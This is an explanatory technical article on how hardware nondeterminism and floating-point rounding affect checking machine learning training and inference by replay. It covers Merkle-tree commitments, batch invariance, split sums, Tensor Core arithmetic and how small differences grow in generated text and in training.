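# Hardware nondeterminism and floating-point reproducibility in the verification of machine learning

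## Why checking a computation by repeating it needs matching bits

Hardware nondeterminism means that the same computation can give slightly different numbers when it runs on another chip, under another version of the software, or while the chip is handling other work. The differences are usually in the last few binary digits of a number, and most people who train or use machine learning models never notice them. A calculation has floating-point reproducibility when the same inputs always give exactly the same bits in the number formats that computers use for fractions.

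Hardware nondeterminism and floating-point reproducibility matter to anyone who wants to check a computation by repeating it. Companies now train and run models for customers who can't see the work. A provider (the party that ran the computation and whose claim is being checked) could stop training early, add poisoned data, or answer prompts with a smaller model than the one the customer pays for. A regulator, or a state that has signed a treaty on AI, could have the same worry about a training run that a developer has declared.

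In principle the provider could supply a mathematical proof that it ran the right program, but generating the proof takes far more computation than running the program. In *Verde*, a protocol for settling disputes over machine learning work, Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) put the overhead at 10,000 times the original computation or more. They cite a proving time of about 15 minutes for one training step of a 125-million-parameter network, which is tiny by current standards. Repeating the computation takes roughly as much work as running it the first time.

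### Replay and commitments

Replay means repeating all or part of a recorded computation to check a claim about it. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, give the example of an education start-up that pays a company to fine-tune the language model Llama-70B on the start-up's teaching data. At agreed intervals during the run, the provider saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model's weights, and computes a cryptographic hash of it. A cryptographic hash is a short string of bits, 256 of them in the common SHA-256 function, that anyone can compute from a file of any size. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same hash. The provider then hashes the checkpoint hashes together in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single root hash remains. The resulting structure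 is called a Merkle tree. Handing over the root commits the provider to its checkpoints, because changing any of them afterwards would produce a different root.

If the start-up becomes suspicious of its model, it asks a verifier to check it. The verifier repeats the training with the same data in the same order, the same random seed and the same settings, then builds a Merkle tree from its own checkpoints. If the roots match, every checkpoint matches. If they differ, the two parties compare hashes from halfway through the run to find which half contains their first disagreement. They keep halving that stretch until they reach two neighbouring checkpoints where they agree on the earlier one but not the later. A judge with very little computing power can then repeat the one step between those checkpoints to see who is wrong.

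For a run of a million steps, that takes about twenty rounds. Arun and colleagues shorten the search by comparing many checkpoints in each round, then continue it inside the disputed step until a single operation remains, such as one matrix multiplication. With 20 checkpoints a round, the parties redo less than 6% of the training during the search.

A provider that serves a finished model can commit to its outputs instead. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform on which the provider signs a receipt containing hashes of the request and the answer. A verifier who doubts the answer runs the request again and checks that the two answers match byte for byte.

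The verifier can replay a random sample of records instead of all of them. If a provider misreports a fraction p of its records and the verifier replays k of them, the chance of hitting at least one false record is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 1% and k at 300, that chance is 95%. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) points out that the total number of records doesn't affect the result as long as it is much larger than k. But this calculation assumes that an honest record always passes. If one honest record in a thousand fails, the same 300 samples will produce at least one false accusation about 26% of the time.

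Honest records do fail, because a hash comparison tests only whether two files are identical, not whether they are close. Changing one bit of a file changes about half the bits of its hash, in a pattern that doesn't reveal the size of the change. A checkpoint of a model with 8 billion parameters, at 32 bits each, holds 256 billion bits. If one of those bits differs, the hashes mismatch as completely as they would for a different model, so the verifier can't tell what differs or by how much.

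Srivastava and colleagues trained the same model on three types of GPU (graphics processing unit, the chip that does most machine learning work). They used the same software version and random seed and switched on the library's settings for deterministic algorithms. The results still diverged. Under those conditions the comparison of roots always fails. Searching for the first disagreement doesn't settle the dispute, because the search ends at the first step that the two chips rounded differently, probably very early in the run, and a judge who repeats that step on yet another chip may well get a third answer.

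### Floating-point numbers and rounding

The disagreement between honest machines starts with how they store numbers. A floating-point number is scientific notation in binary. It has one sign bit, some exponent bits that set the scale, and some mantissa bits that hold the digits:

value = (−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − bias) × 1.mantissa

The bias is a constant of the format that allows for negative exponents. The leading 1 is not stored, because every number in normal form begins with it. NVIDIA's white paper *Floating Point and IEEE 754 Compliance for NVIDIA GPUs* gives −192 as an example, with a negative sign, a scale of 2⁷ = 128, and the digits 1.5.

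More exponent bits give a number format a wider range and more mantissa bits give it finer steps, but every added bit slows computation. *Balancing Inexactness in Mixed Precision Matrix Computations* (Carson, 2026) lists NVIDIA's H100 chip at 67 trillion operations a second in a 64-bit format, 1,979 trillion in the 16-bit formats and 3,958 trillion in 8 bits. Machine learning has moved to small formats for this speed. The table shows the bit layouts and ranges of four of them, as given in *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026).

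| Format | Sign / exponent / mantissa bits | Largest value | Unit roundoff | Different values from 1 up to just below 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1 / 8 / 23 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 2⁻²⁴, about 0.00000006 | 8,388,608 |
| FP16 | 1 / 5 / 10 | 65,504 | 2⁻¹¹, about 0.0005 | 1,024 |
| BF16 | 1 / 8 / 7 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 2⁻⁸, about 0.004 | 128 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 1 / 4 / 3 | 448 | 2⁻⁴, about 0.06 | 8 |

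BF16 has the same range as FP32 but far fewer digits of precision. FP16 has more digits than BF16, but its largest finite value is 65,504. The FP8 format E5M2 has one more exponent bit and one fewer mantissa bit than E4M3, another FP8 format.

The unit roundoff, usually written u, is the largest relative error that one rounding can introduce. Under IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic, an addition or multiplication gives the exact result rounded to the format's nearest number, and in case of a tie to the neighbour whose last bit is 0. Carson writes this as

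fl(x op y) = (x op y)(1 + δ), with |δ| ≤ u

where fl stands for the computed result and op for any of the four basic operations. The bound holds as long as the result stays within the format's range. In BF16, then, a single addition can be off by 0.4%. GPUs soften this by multiplying in a small format and keeping the running sum in FP32, which makes the errors much smaller without getting rid of them.

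*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives a simpler example in decimal. In a format that keeps three significant digits, adding 1230 and 23.4 gives 1250 instead of the exact sum, 1253.4. Later steps cannot recover the lost 3.4. The amount lost at each step depends on the sizes of the two numbers being added, so it depends on the order of the additions.

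Badash and colleagues show that the order of addition can change the result, using three FP16 numbers: 65504, −65504 and 1. Adding the first two gives 0, and adding 1 then gives 1. If −65504 and 1 are added first, the exact sum is −65503, which FP16 cannot represent because its numbers are 32 apart at this size. The sum therefore rounds to −65504, and adding 65504 gives 0.

Unlike ordinary addition, floating-point addition is not associative, so (a + b) + c may not equal a + (b + c). The difference is usually small. In an FP32 example from NVIDIA's white paper, adding three numbers in two different orders gives totals that differ by one unit in the last binary place. But the number of possible totals grows quickly as more numbers are added. Thinking Machines took four numbers between 10⁻¹⁰ and 1 together with their negatives, so that the true sum was zero, and added the eight numbers in 10,000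 random orders. This gave 102 different totals, all within 10⁻¹⁶ of zero, and even differences this small change a hash of the result.

Two chips can both work correctly and still get different bits for the same matrix product. IEEE 754 fixes the result of each single addition, so any two chips that follow the standard and perform the same operations in the same order get the same bits, but it doesn't prescribe an order for a long sum. Each entry in the product of two 2,048-by-2,048 matrices is a sum of 2,048 products, and programmers divide the work of computing the matrix's roughly four million entries among a GPU's many cores in whatever way runs fastest.

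The file that describes a model usually doesn't specify the order of operations either. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, observe that verifying the behaviour of a floating-point network requires knowing the order of all its operations, and that ONNX, the standard format for exchanging networks, doesn't record it. So the claim "this model gave this answer to this prompt" is compatible with many different strings of bits, all of them correct.

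### Three meanings of "deterministic"

NVIDIA's post *Controlling Floating-Point Determinism in NVIDIA CCCL* (2026) defines a computation as deterministic if several runs on the same input data produce the same bits. In practice, people use "deterministic" for three different claims, and one can be true of a system while another is false.

The weakest form of reproducibility is that repeated runs give the same bits on the same chip, with the same software and input shapes. This is usually called run-to-run determinism, and it is fairly common. Thinking Machines multiplied the same two BF16 matrices a thousand times on one GPU and got identical bits every time, even though many cores worked in parallel.

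Batch invariance is a stricter requirement than run-to-run determinism. A batch-invariant system gives a request the same bits whatever other requests share its batch. Servers process requests from many users together in a batch, and a kernel (the program that carries out one operation on the GPU) may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. Without batch invariance, a server can be run-to-run deterministic and still look random to its users, who can't control how many other people are sending requests.

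Different chips can give different bits for the same calculation. Badash and colleagues multiplied the vectors [65504, 1, −65504, 1] and [1, 0.001, 1, 0.001] on two NVIDIA chips. The true answer is 0.002, but an A100 gave 0.0020 and an L40S gave 0. This is surprising because the same paper later reports that the matrix units in the L40S's generation of chips have the same structure as those in the A100's. The cause may lie in the software that ran on each chip, but a verifier would see a mismatch whatever the cause.

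NVIDIA's library lets programmers choose whether sums are guaranteed to produce the same bits on different GPUs, only on the same GPU, or not at all. It doesn't yet offer this choice for other operations.

A verifier's equipment and records determine which claim it needs. Run-to-run determinism is enough if the verifier has the provider's type of chip, the provider's software and a log of every batch. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* notes that the log doesn't need the batch size if the provider uses batch-invariant kernels. A verifier with different chips needs the bits to match across hardware, or some substitute. Alves and colleagues avoid this problem by claiming identical bytes only when the GPU architecture, driver version, software container, random seed and rule for choosing words all stay the same. Each request on their platform names these settings.

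### Removing the differences or accepting them

Designers can try to remove mismatches between honest parties. Arun and colleagues do this with a library of common operations that add numbers in one fixed order on every chip. Srivastava and colleagues have the provider record which way it rounded certain results, so that the verifier can copy those choices. Badash and colleagues leave the provider's software unchanged and imitate the matrix arithmetic of the provider's chip on an ordinary processor. Where such a method works, hashes become useful again, and a mismatch means that somebody cheated or a machine broke. The drawback is slower computation, more storage, or limits on which hardware and software people can use.

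The alternative is to accept small differences, as *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) does for chains of AI steps. Before the work begins, the parties agree on a way to measure the distance between two outputs and a threshold for each step. A repeated run passes if its distance stays within the threshold. This doesn't require slower kernels or a particular chip, but the verifier needs the numbers themselves because hashes can't be used to measure the distance between them. For training, Srivastava and colleagues estimate that an earlier scheme, which compares the weights directly, would need more than 140 times as much storage as theirs if it did so at every step. Badash and colleagues also warn that a malicious provider could exploit the tolerance by making harmful changes small enough to pass for rounding.

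## Where the differing bits come from

Most causes of differing bits change the order of additions. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, describe a sum on a GPU as a tree whose leaves are the numbers and in which each addition joins two branches. Adding n numbers takes n − 1 additions, but the tree can be one long chain or a balanced tree about log₂ n levels deep. The balanced tree is faster because many additions can run at once. Kernels that build different trees from the same numbers can get different bits.

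### Additions in no fixed order

The older explanation of GPU nondeterminism is a race between cores. Suppose 100 cores each have to add one number to the same total. A programmer can use atomic addition, a hardware operation that guarantees every number is added but doesn't guarantee the order. The cores then add their numbers in the order they finish, so the same program with the same inputs can give different bits on two successive runs, even on the same chip.

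In September 2025 Thinking Machines argued that this explanation is correct for some kernels but doesn't account for language models that answer the same question differently on different occasions. A forward pass computes a model's logits, the scores it gives to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), from its input. It usually contains no atomic additions. If there are 500 sums to compute, each core can take whole sums, so no two cores add to the same total. If there are too few sums to keep the cores busy, the kernel can split each sum among several cores and add up their partial totals in a fixed order. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) also state in *LLM-42* that the kernels in a language model's forward pass don't use atomic additions, and Bao, Wang and Chen (2026) call them uncommon there in *God Does Not Play Dice*. So the forward pass is normally run-to-run deterministic.

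The race still matters in training. A backward pass works out how each weight should change, and many cores may contribute to the same gradient. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large language model, lists three places where its training could vary between runs:

- In the backward pass of attention, the operation that lets each token draw on earlier ones, the usual method adds up gradients with atomic additions.
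- In layers that spread their work over many GPUs, several GPUs write to one buffer at the same time, and the positions they get in it can vary.
- One small matrix multiplication needs its sums cut into pieces, and a simple version of that kernel adds the pieces in no fixed order.

DeepSeek's engineers removed the atomic additions in attention by giving each core its own buffer and adding the buffers in a fixed order. According to Thinking Machines, the backward pass of the attention kernel FlashAttention is the only common operation in language models where avoiding atomic additions substantially reduces performance. One popular version avoids them but does 40% more arithmetic. The machine learning framework PyTorch has a setting that uses deterministic algorithms where they exist and raises an error for operations known to have none.

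Srivastava and colleagues list memory delays as one reason training diverges between types of GPU. An A100 has 40 MB of second-level cache and an H100 has 50 MB, so data reach the cores at different times. But a delay can change the bits only if the order of additions depends on which core finishes first, as it does with atomic additions. In a kernel with a fixed order, a delay only makes the result arrive later. Atomic additions are a problem for a verifier because an ordinary log doesn't record the order in which thousands of cores finished.

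### One sum, split two ways

A kernel that always adds in the same order for a given input shape can still use different orders for different shapes. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a row of four numbers, a, b, c and d, on a GPU with two cores. If the row arrives alone, the kernel splits it to keep both cores busy and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If four rows arrive together, each core can take whole rows, so the kernel adds the same row from left to right, as ((a + b) + c) + d.

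Suppose a format keeps three significant decimal digits, a is 1000, and b, c and d are each 4. The exact sum a + b + c + d is 1012.

- From left to right, 1000 + 4 is 1004, which rounds to 1000. Adding the other two 4s has the same effect, so the total is 1000.
- With the sum split, one core gets 1000 for a + b and the other gets 8 for c + d. Their sum is 1008, which rounds to 1010.

Every rounding in both calculations is correct. The total changed because three other rows arrived at the same time.

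Programmers call this technique split-K in matrix multiplication, where K is the length of each sum, and split-KV in attention. Bao and colleagues show part of an attention kernel in which the number of pieces depends on the batch size. For requests with long contexts, the code divides 528 by eight times the batch size, rounds up, and caps the result at 64. The kernel therefore splits each sum into 64 pieces when a request runs alone, 9 in a batch of 8, and 2 in a batch of 64. They also examined 83 released kernels that AI agents had written and for which batch size was relevant, and confirmed that 19 broke batch invariance. Ordinary correctness tests compare a kernel's output with a reference and allow small differences, so a kernel can pass them and still break batch invariance.

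Splitting also happens inside closed software such as cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix arithmetic, whose documentation doesn't fully describe how it orders its sums. Yang and colleagues worked out where it splits them by testing sums whose terms were all zero except 1024, −1024 and a tiny number, 2⁻¹⁵. The tiny number is lost to rounding if it is combined with 1024 in a running total, but it survives if the two large numbers cancel in a different piece. By moving the large pair along a sum of 576 terms, they found that cuBLAS had split it into three pieces of 192 on NVIDIA's GB300 chip.

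### Kernel choice and autotuning

Splitting is one of several decisions that depend on the shape of the input. According to Yang and colleagues, cuBLAS chooses its kernel based on the dimensions of the matrices, using a cost model that NVIDIA doesn't publish. Kernels can also use different hardware instructions. NVIDIA chips have Tensor Cores, units that multiply small blocks of a matrix at once. Thinking Machines points out that a Tensor Core instruction built for 256 rows wastes most of its work on a batch of 32, so a fast library uses a smaller instruction. For a single row, the fastest kernels usually don't use Tensor Cores. Each of these choices can change how the products are grouped and rounded.

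Some software uses an autotuner, which compiles many versions of a kernel, times them on the machine, and keeps the fastest for each input shape. Timings vary a little, so if two versions are nearly equal in speed, the autotuner may choose a different one when the program restarts. The two versions may give different bits even though they carry out the same mathematics. PyTorch's documentation suggests its own benchmarking feature for programs that don't need reproducibility across executions. A provider can remove this source of differences by saving the autotuner's choices and giving them to the verifier.

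Only some of the settings that an autotuner changes affect the bits. Yang and colleagues separate the settings that affect only speed, such as how early a kernel loads its data or how it divides the output matrix among cores, from those that affect the arithmetic. A replay has to match only the settings that affect the arithmetic, which include where a kernel splits the sum, how precisely it stores the partial totals, and how many products one instruction combines.

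### Changing load on a server

A language model server adds new requests to its batch and removes finished ones between steps, as Zhao and colleagues describe, so the batch size may change many times while the model generates a single answer. Thinking Machines identifies this variation as the main reason hosted models give different answers to the same prompt, even though each kernel produces identical results when its input shape is fixed. The company adds that servers running on CPUs or Google's TPUs have the same problem.

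To isolate the effect, Thinking Machines multiplied a single row by a large matrix, then multiplied 2,048 rows, starting with that one, by the same matrix and compared the two results for that row. The largest difference was 1,669.25, and it should be the same each time the test runs on the same chip and software. The effect is usually smaller. The test matrices contain evenly spaced values from −1,000 to 1,000, so each result is the sum of thousands of positive and negative products, many close to a million in size, that mostly cancel.

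The company also tested a complete model. It sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the language model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times and generated 1,000 tokens each time. It used greedy decoding, which always picks the highest-scoring token, so there was no deliberate randomness. The 1,000 runs gave 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All the runs agreed for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, after "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in", 992 runs continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

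When Thinking Machines repeated the test with batch-invariant kernels, which add in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. This is the strongest evidence for the company's diagnosis, because the prompt and the model had not changed, but it covers only one prompt on one model. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *Vosti*, comparing the complete set of logits bit by bit instead of the final text. They processed prompts alone and in batches of different sizes on vLLM, a popular open-source server program. With Llama-3.1-8B, 177 of 296 comparisons matched in vLLM's default mode, and all 296 matched in its batch-invariant mode.

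The batch-invariant mode still failed in some comparisons with another model, Gemma3-4B. With FlashAttention 3, only 193 of 296 matched. Qin and colleagues traced some of these failures to the way the attention kernel handles a limit in some of Gemma's attention layers, which use only a window of recent tokens. The length of the longest text in the batch determines whether the kernel has to apply that limit. This also affects how the kernel divides its work, so one long request can change the bits of a short one.

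A verifier with the right chip and software may not need the other users' prompts to reproduce a batch. Gond and colleagues find that most kernels in a language model are position-invariant, which means a request gets the same bits in any slot of a batch as long as the batch's shape stays the same. The contents of the other slots don't enter the request's sums, so for these kernels a verifier could record the shape and fill the other slots with dummy data. The exceptions include attention with split-KV and a form of matrix multiplication called stream-K, which splits the sums differently for different parts of the output.

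### Prompt chunks and cached results

Servers also vary how they process a single request. They process many known tokens at once in prefill, usually the prompt, and generate new tokens one step at a time in decode. A server may split the prefill of a long prompt into several chunks so that it doesn't delay other users. It stores intermediate results for each token, called keys and values, in a KV cache, and can reuse them for a later prompt that begins with the same text.

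Thinking Machines gives an example of how reusing cached tokens can change a sum. An attention kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens and handles cached and new tokens separately. If 80 tokens are cached and 48 are new, it needs three blocks for the cached tokens and two for the new ones, with one block in each group partly empty. If all 128 tokens are new, it needs four full blocks. The kernel therefore combines five partial results in the first case and four in the second, even though the text is the same.

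Qin and colleagues tested these variations on vLLM's default mode with Llama-3.1-8B. When they changed the size of the prompt chunks, 49 of 90 comparisons matched. When they compared a prompt that reused cached results with the same prompt processed from scratch, 3 of 14 matched. They also generated answers token by token and then fed the finished text back through prefill, which gave identical logits at only 53 of 384 positions. The last comparison matters for replay because a verifier that already has the answer can check it much faster with prefill than by generating it again.

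Fixing the number of pieces in each sum doesn't always solve the problem. In SGLang, another open-source server, one set of attention kernels uses different numerical methods for prefill and decode. Even in SGLang's deterministic mode, prefill and decode with those kernels matched at 3 of 384 positions for Llama-3.1-8B.

### Expert routing

A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a small router that sends each token to a few of them. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) warn in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* that a small numerical change can make the router select entirely different experts. If the router gives two experts almost the same score, a change in the last bit can reverse their order, and the token then passes through different weights.

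Other requests can also affect routing more directly. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) notes that routing can depend on a server's load as well as on tiny numerical changes. For example, some systems limit how many tokens an expert accepts from one batch, and they drop the extra tokens or send them elsewhere. Fixing the order of additions doesn't prevent this, because the other requests change which computation the model performs. Qwen3-235B is a mixture-of-experts model, and its 1,000 answers became identical once the kernels were batch-invariant, so load seems to have affected routing in that test only through rounding, if at all.

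### Sums across several GPUs

Large models don't fit on one GPU, so providers divide them. Tensor parallelism splits the matrices of each layer across several GPUs. Some layers give each GPU its own columns of the output, so no sum crosses from one GPU to another. In other layers the division cuts through the sums themselves. With C GPUs, each GPU multiplies its slice of the input, Xᵢ, by its slice of the weights, Wᵢ, and the system then adds the partial results:

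XW = X₁W₁ + X₂W₂ + … + X_C W_C

Going from two GPUs to four splits each of these sums in new places, as with the row of four numbers. Zhang and colleagues ran the same mathematics problems on 1, 2, 4 and 8 GPUs and got different outputs from each setup. Batch-invariant kernels don't prevent this, because they fix the order of additions only within each GPU. Other ways of dividing the work cause less trouble. Putting different layers on different GPUs doesn't change the bits, and giving each GPU a full copy of the model and a share of the requests has the same effect as changing the batch size.

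The method of adding across GPUs also affects the result. In ring all-reduce, a common method, the GPUs pass partial totals around a circle, and different parts of the array start at different GPUs. The order of additions for a number therefore depends on its position in the array, which can change with the batch. Gond and colleagues list ring all-reduce as neither batch-invariant nor position-invariant, while tree-based all-reduce with suitable settings is both.

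### Compilers, drivers and library versions

The same source code can compile to different arithmetic. Many chips can multiply two numbers and add a third in one instruction that rounds once, while separate instructions round after the multiplication and again after the addition. A compiler may use either form. In three-digit decimal, 1.23 × 4.56 is 5.6088, which rounds to 5.61. Subtracting 5.61 in a separate step gives 0, but the combined instruction subtracts before it rounds and gives −0.0012. Compilers also have "fast-math" settings that allow less exact arithmetic in exchange for speed, and DeepSeek's engineers turn these off by default.

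Yang and colleagues describe lower-level changes that a programmer is unlikely to notice. NVIDIA's assembler, which turns a compiled kernel into machine code, may reorder additions that it classifies as safe to reorder. If a program comes without machine code for a particular chip, the graphics driver generates it when the program loads, so a driver update can change the bits of an unedited program's output.

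Changing the library version can also change the bits. According to the cuBLAS documentation, as quoted by a user in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *cublasSgemm produces non-trivially different results in CUDA 9.1 vs CUDA 8.0*, each version is designed to give the same bits at every run on GPUs with the same architecture and number of cores, but NVIDIA doesn't guarantee this across versions. A verifier should therefore check the number of cores as well as the chip's generation. Elsewhere in its documentation, NVIDIA warns that the same matrix routine with the same inputs may give different bits if the number of threads or the spacing of the matrix in memory changes. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* page doesn't guarantee complete reproducibility across releases, individual code changes or platforms.

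### Inside Tensor Cores

Two chips running identical software can also get different results from a single instruction. Tensor Cores don't follow the IEEE 754 rules for rounding each addition. Khattak and Mikaitis (2025), in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, report that the results of one multiply-and-add instruction aren't reproducible across GPU generations. They built software models of the Tensor Cores in NVIDIA's V100, A100, H100 and B200.

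Badash and colleagues reconstructed the steps for chips of the A100's generation. The Tensor Core multiplies the FP16 inputs with extra internal precision and collects the products in groups. Within a group, it shifts the products to a common scale, cuts off the bits that no longer fit, and adds what remains. It converts the total to the output format only at the end. *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* (2025) used a theorem prover to generate test inputs for Tensor Cores, and confirmed that they don't put intermediate sums back into standard form as IEEE 754 addition does. It also found that, on the older Volta generation, the order of the terms inside an instruction doesn't affect the result. Chips can differ in the size of the groups and the number of extra bits they keep.

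The number format also matters. Yang and colleagues found that two matrix instructions on the GB300 gave the same bits for FP16 and BF16 inputs but not for FP8, where the hardware keeps its running sums at lower precision. All the causes in the table can produce differences between machines that work correctly. A faulty chip can also give different bits, but then at least one of the results is wrong.

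| Cause | When the bits can change | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic additions | From run to run, with everything else fixed | Give each core its own buffer and add the buffers in a fixed order |
| Autotuning by timing | When the program restarts or moves to another machine | Save the chosen settings and reuse them |
| Kernel choice and split sums under changing load | From batch to batch | Use batch-invariant kernels, or log the batch shapes and replay them |
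| Prompt chunking, cache reuse, prefill or decode | When the server processes the same text in different steps | Use the same order of additions for every path, or log the path |
| Expert routing | From batch to batch | Use batch-invariant kernels and routing rules that ignore other requests |
| Sums across GPUs | When the number of GPUs changes; with ring all-reduce, also from batch to batch | Use one addition tree for any number of GPUs |
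| Compiler or driver | After a new build or a driver update | Fix the versions and settings, and supply finished machine code |
| Library version | After an upgrade | Fix the version |
| Tensor Core design | Between chip generations, and sometimes between instructions on one chip | Use the same chip and instructions, or reproduce their rounding in software |

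## How tiny differences grow in generated text and in training

A difference in the last bits of a sum matters to a verifier mainly because it can lead to larger differences. In generated text, it may have no visible effect for a hundred tokens until it changes one token, and the model then continues from the changed text. In training, each update starts from the weights that the previous update produced, so a difference carries over from step to step and may grow.

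### Near ties between tokens

With greedy decoding, rounding can change the text only by changing which token has the highest logit. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) states that this happens exactly when rounding raises another token's logit, relative to the leading token's, by more than the gap between them. If the two highest logits are 20 and 17, a change of a few hundredths has no effect.

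When the top two logits are close, the same change can determine which token the model outputs. BF16 has only 8 significant bits, so its values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart (*Vega-Fafnir*, 2026). Suppose a kernel computes a logit of 20.07 for token A and 20.05 for token B, then stores both in BF16. The nearest BF16 values are 20 and 20.125, and their midpoint is 20.0625, so A rounds up to 20.125, B rounds down to 20, and the model outputs A. Another kernel adds the same products in a different order and, before rounding, gets 20.06 for A and 20.07 for B, which differ from the first kernel's results by at most 0.02. Now A rounds down, B rounds up, and the model outputs B.

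*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares two runs of a model on the same question. In the first run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the second, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the model wrote "have" instead. The ratio of two tokens' probabilities is e raised to the difference between their logits, so the logits differed by 0.125 in the first run and by almost zero in the second. This fits a change of one BF16 step.

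*Vega-Fafnir* examined rounding noise in speculative decoding, in which a server drafts several tokens ahead and the model checks them together. The top two logits were exactly tied at 1.5% of all positions, but at 39.2% of the positions where the text first diverged. They were within 0.25 of each other in all but one of 296 divergences.

The rate of changed tokens therefore depends on the size of the noise and on how often the model is nearly undecided. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) derives a formula for small random noise:

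share of tokens that change ≈ ρ(0) × σ / √π

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each logit, and ρ(0) is the density of positions where the gap between the top two logits is close to zero. In one set of *Vega-Fafnir*'s measurements, 4.5% of positions had a gap of 0.25 or less, which makes ρ(0) roughly 0.18. With σ at 0.05, about one token in 200 would change. If each position carried that risk independently, a 200-token answer would be unchanged 37% of the time and a 1,000-token answer less than 1% of the time. This shows why long answers are much harder to reproduce than short ones, but the estimate is rough because the formula assumes independent Gaussian noise. According to *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, rounding errors in different logits are neither Gaussian nor independent.

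### The same questions on twelve set-ups

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on whole answers by running four language models with greedy decoding on every combination of two GPU types (L40S and A100), two GPU counts (2 and 4) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32). The two reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought, could use up to 32,768 tokens per answer, and the other two could use up to 2,048. The table gives the results on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems. The accuracy columns show the standard deviation across the 12 set-ups, in percentage points. The length columns show the standard deviation of each answer's length in tokens, averaged over the problems.

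| Model | Accuracy, BF16 | Accuracy, FP16 | Accuracy, FP32 | Length, BF16 | Length, FP16 | Length, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 9,190 | 5,990 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 9,349 | 7,822 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 211 | 48 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 119 | 50 | 0 |

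The paper's abstract describes these results as up to 9% variation in accuracy and a 9,000-token difference in length. Both figures are standard deviations, so the full range is wider. For 12 results to have a standard deviation of 9.15 points, the best and worst must be at least 17 points apart. But AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so a single changed answer moves the score by 3.3 points. On the larger MATH500 test, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.04 points in BF16.

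The effect on individual answers was large on both tests. Yuan and colleagues define the divergence index as the first position at which two answers to the same question differ. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on MATH500, more than 90% of questions produced answers that diverged in BF16, often early in the text. In FP32 only 2.2% did, usually much later. FP32 makes the noise so small that it rarely changes which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen, although the logits can still differ in their last bits. A hash of the text would therefore usually match between runs, even though a hash of the logits might not.

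FP32 takes about twice the memory and time of BF16. Yuan and colleagues propose a compromise called LayerCast, which stores the weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 just before each multiplication. It kept divergence below 3.4% and used 34% less memory than full FP32.

They also compared how much the probability of the chosen token varied in each set-up before any text diverged. It varied more with 4 GPUs than with 2, more with small batches than with large ones, and slightly more on A100s than on L40S chips. Their explanations, such as that 4 GPUs allow more ways to order the sums, are plausible, but they didn't test them separately.

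When Yuan and colleagues repeated the tests with random sampling and averaged the accuracy over several runs, the averages still differed between set-ups, usually more in BF16 than in FP32. A researcher can reduce this variation by averaging over more runs, but that doesn't help a verifier who is checking one recorded answer.

Once two runs differ in one token, comparing the later text is of little use to the verifier, because the model is responding to a different context in each run. A verifier can avoid this by feeding the provider's recorded tokens to the model and comparing the scores at each position. If the verifier's model would have chosen a different token at position 103, that counts as one near tie, and the scores at position 104 are still computed from the same preceding tokens as in the provider's run.

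### How a gap passes from one update to the next

Training has a similar feedback loop, but the weights carry the difference instead of the words. In the simplest method, gradient descent, each step computes the gradient of the loss (the model's error on a batch of data) and moves the weights a short distance against it. Let θₜ be the provider's weights before step t, and let δₜ be the verifier's weights minus the provider's. If both use the same batch and the same learning rate η, the gap after the step is

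δₜ₊₁ = δₜ − η[gₜ(θₜ + δₜ) − gₜ(θₜ)] + rₜ

where gₜ is the gradient and rₜ is any new rounding difference from that step. For a small gap, the change in the gradient is roughly Hₜδₜ. Hₜ is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. This gives the linearised form:

δₜ₊₁ ≈ (I − ηHₜ)δₜ + rₜ

I is the identity matrix, which leaves a gap unchanged. Along a direction in which the loss has curvature h, the step multiplies the gap by 1 − ηh. With a learning rate of 0.1:

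- If h is 5, the factor is 0.5 and the gap halves at each step. Both runs are rolling towards the bottom of the same valley.
- If h is 0, the factor is 1 and the gap stays the same.
- If h is −1, the factor is 1.1. The runs are on opposite sides of a ridge, and after 100 steps the gap is nearly 14,000 times as large.
- If h is 25, the factor is −1.5. Each step overshoots the valley floor, so the gap changes sign and grows by half.

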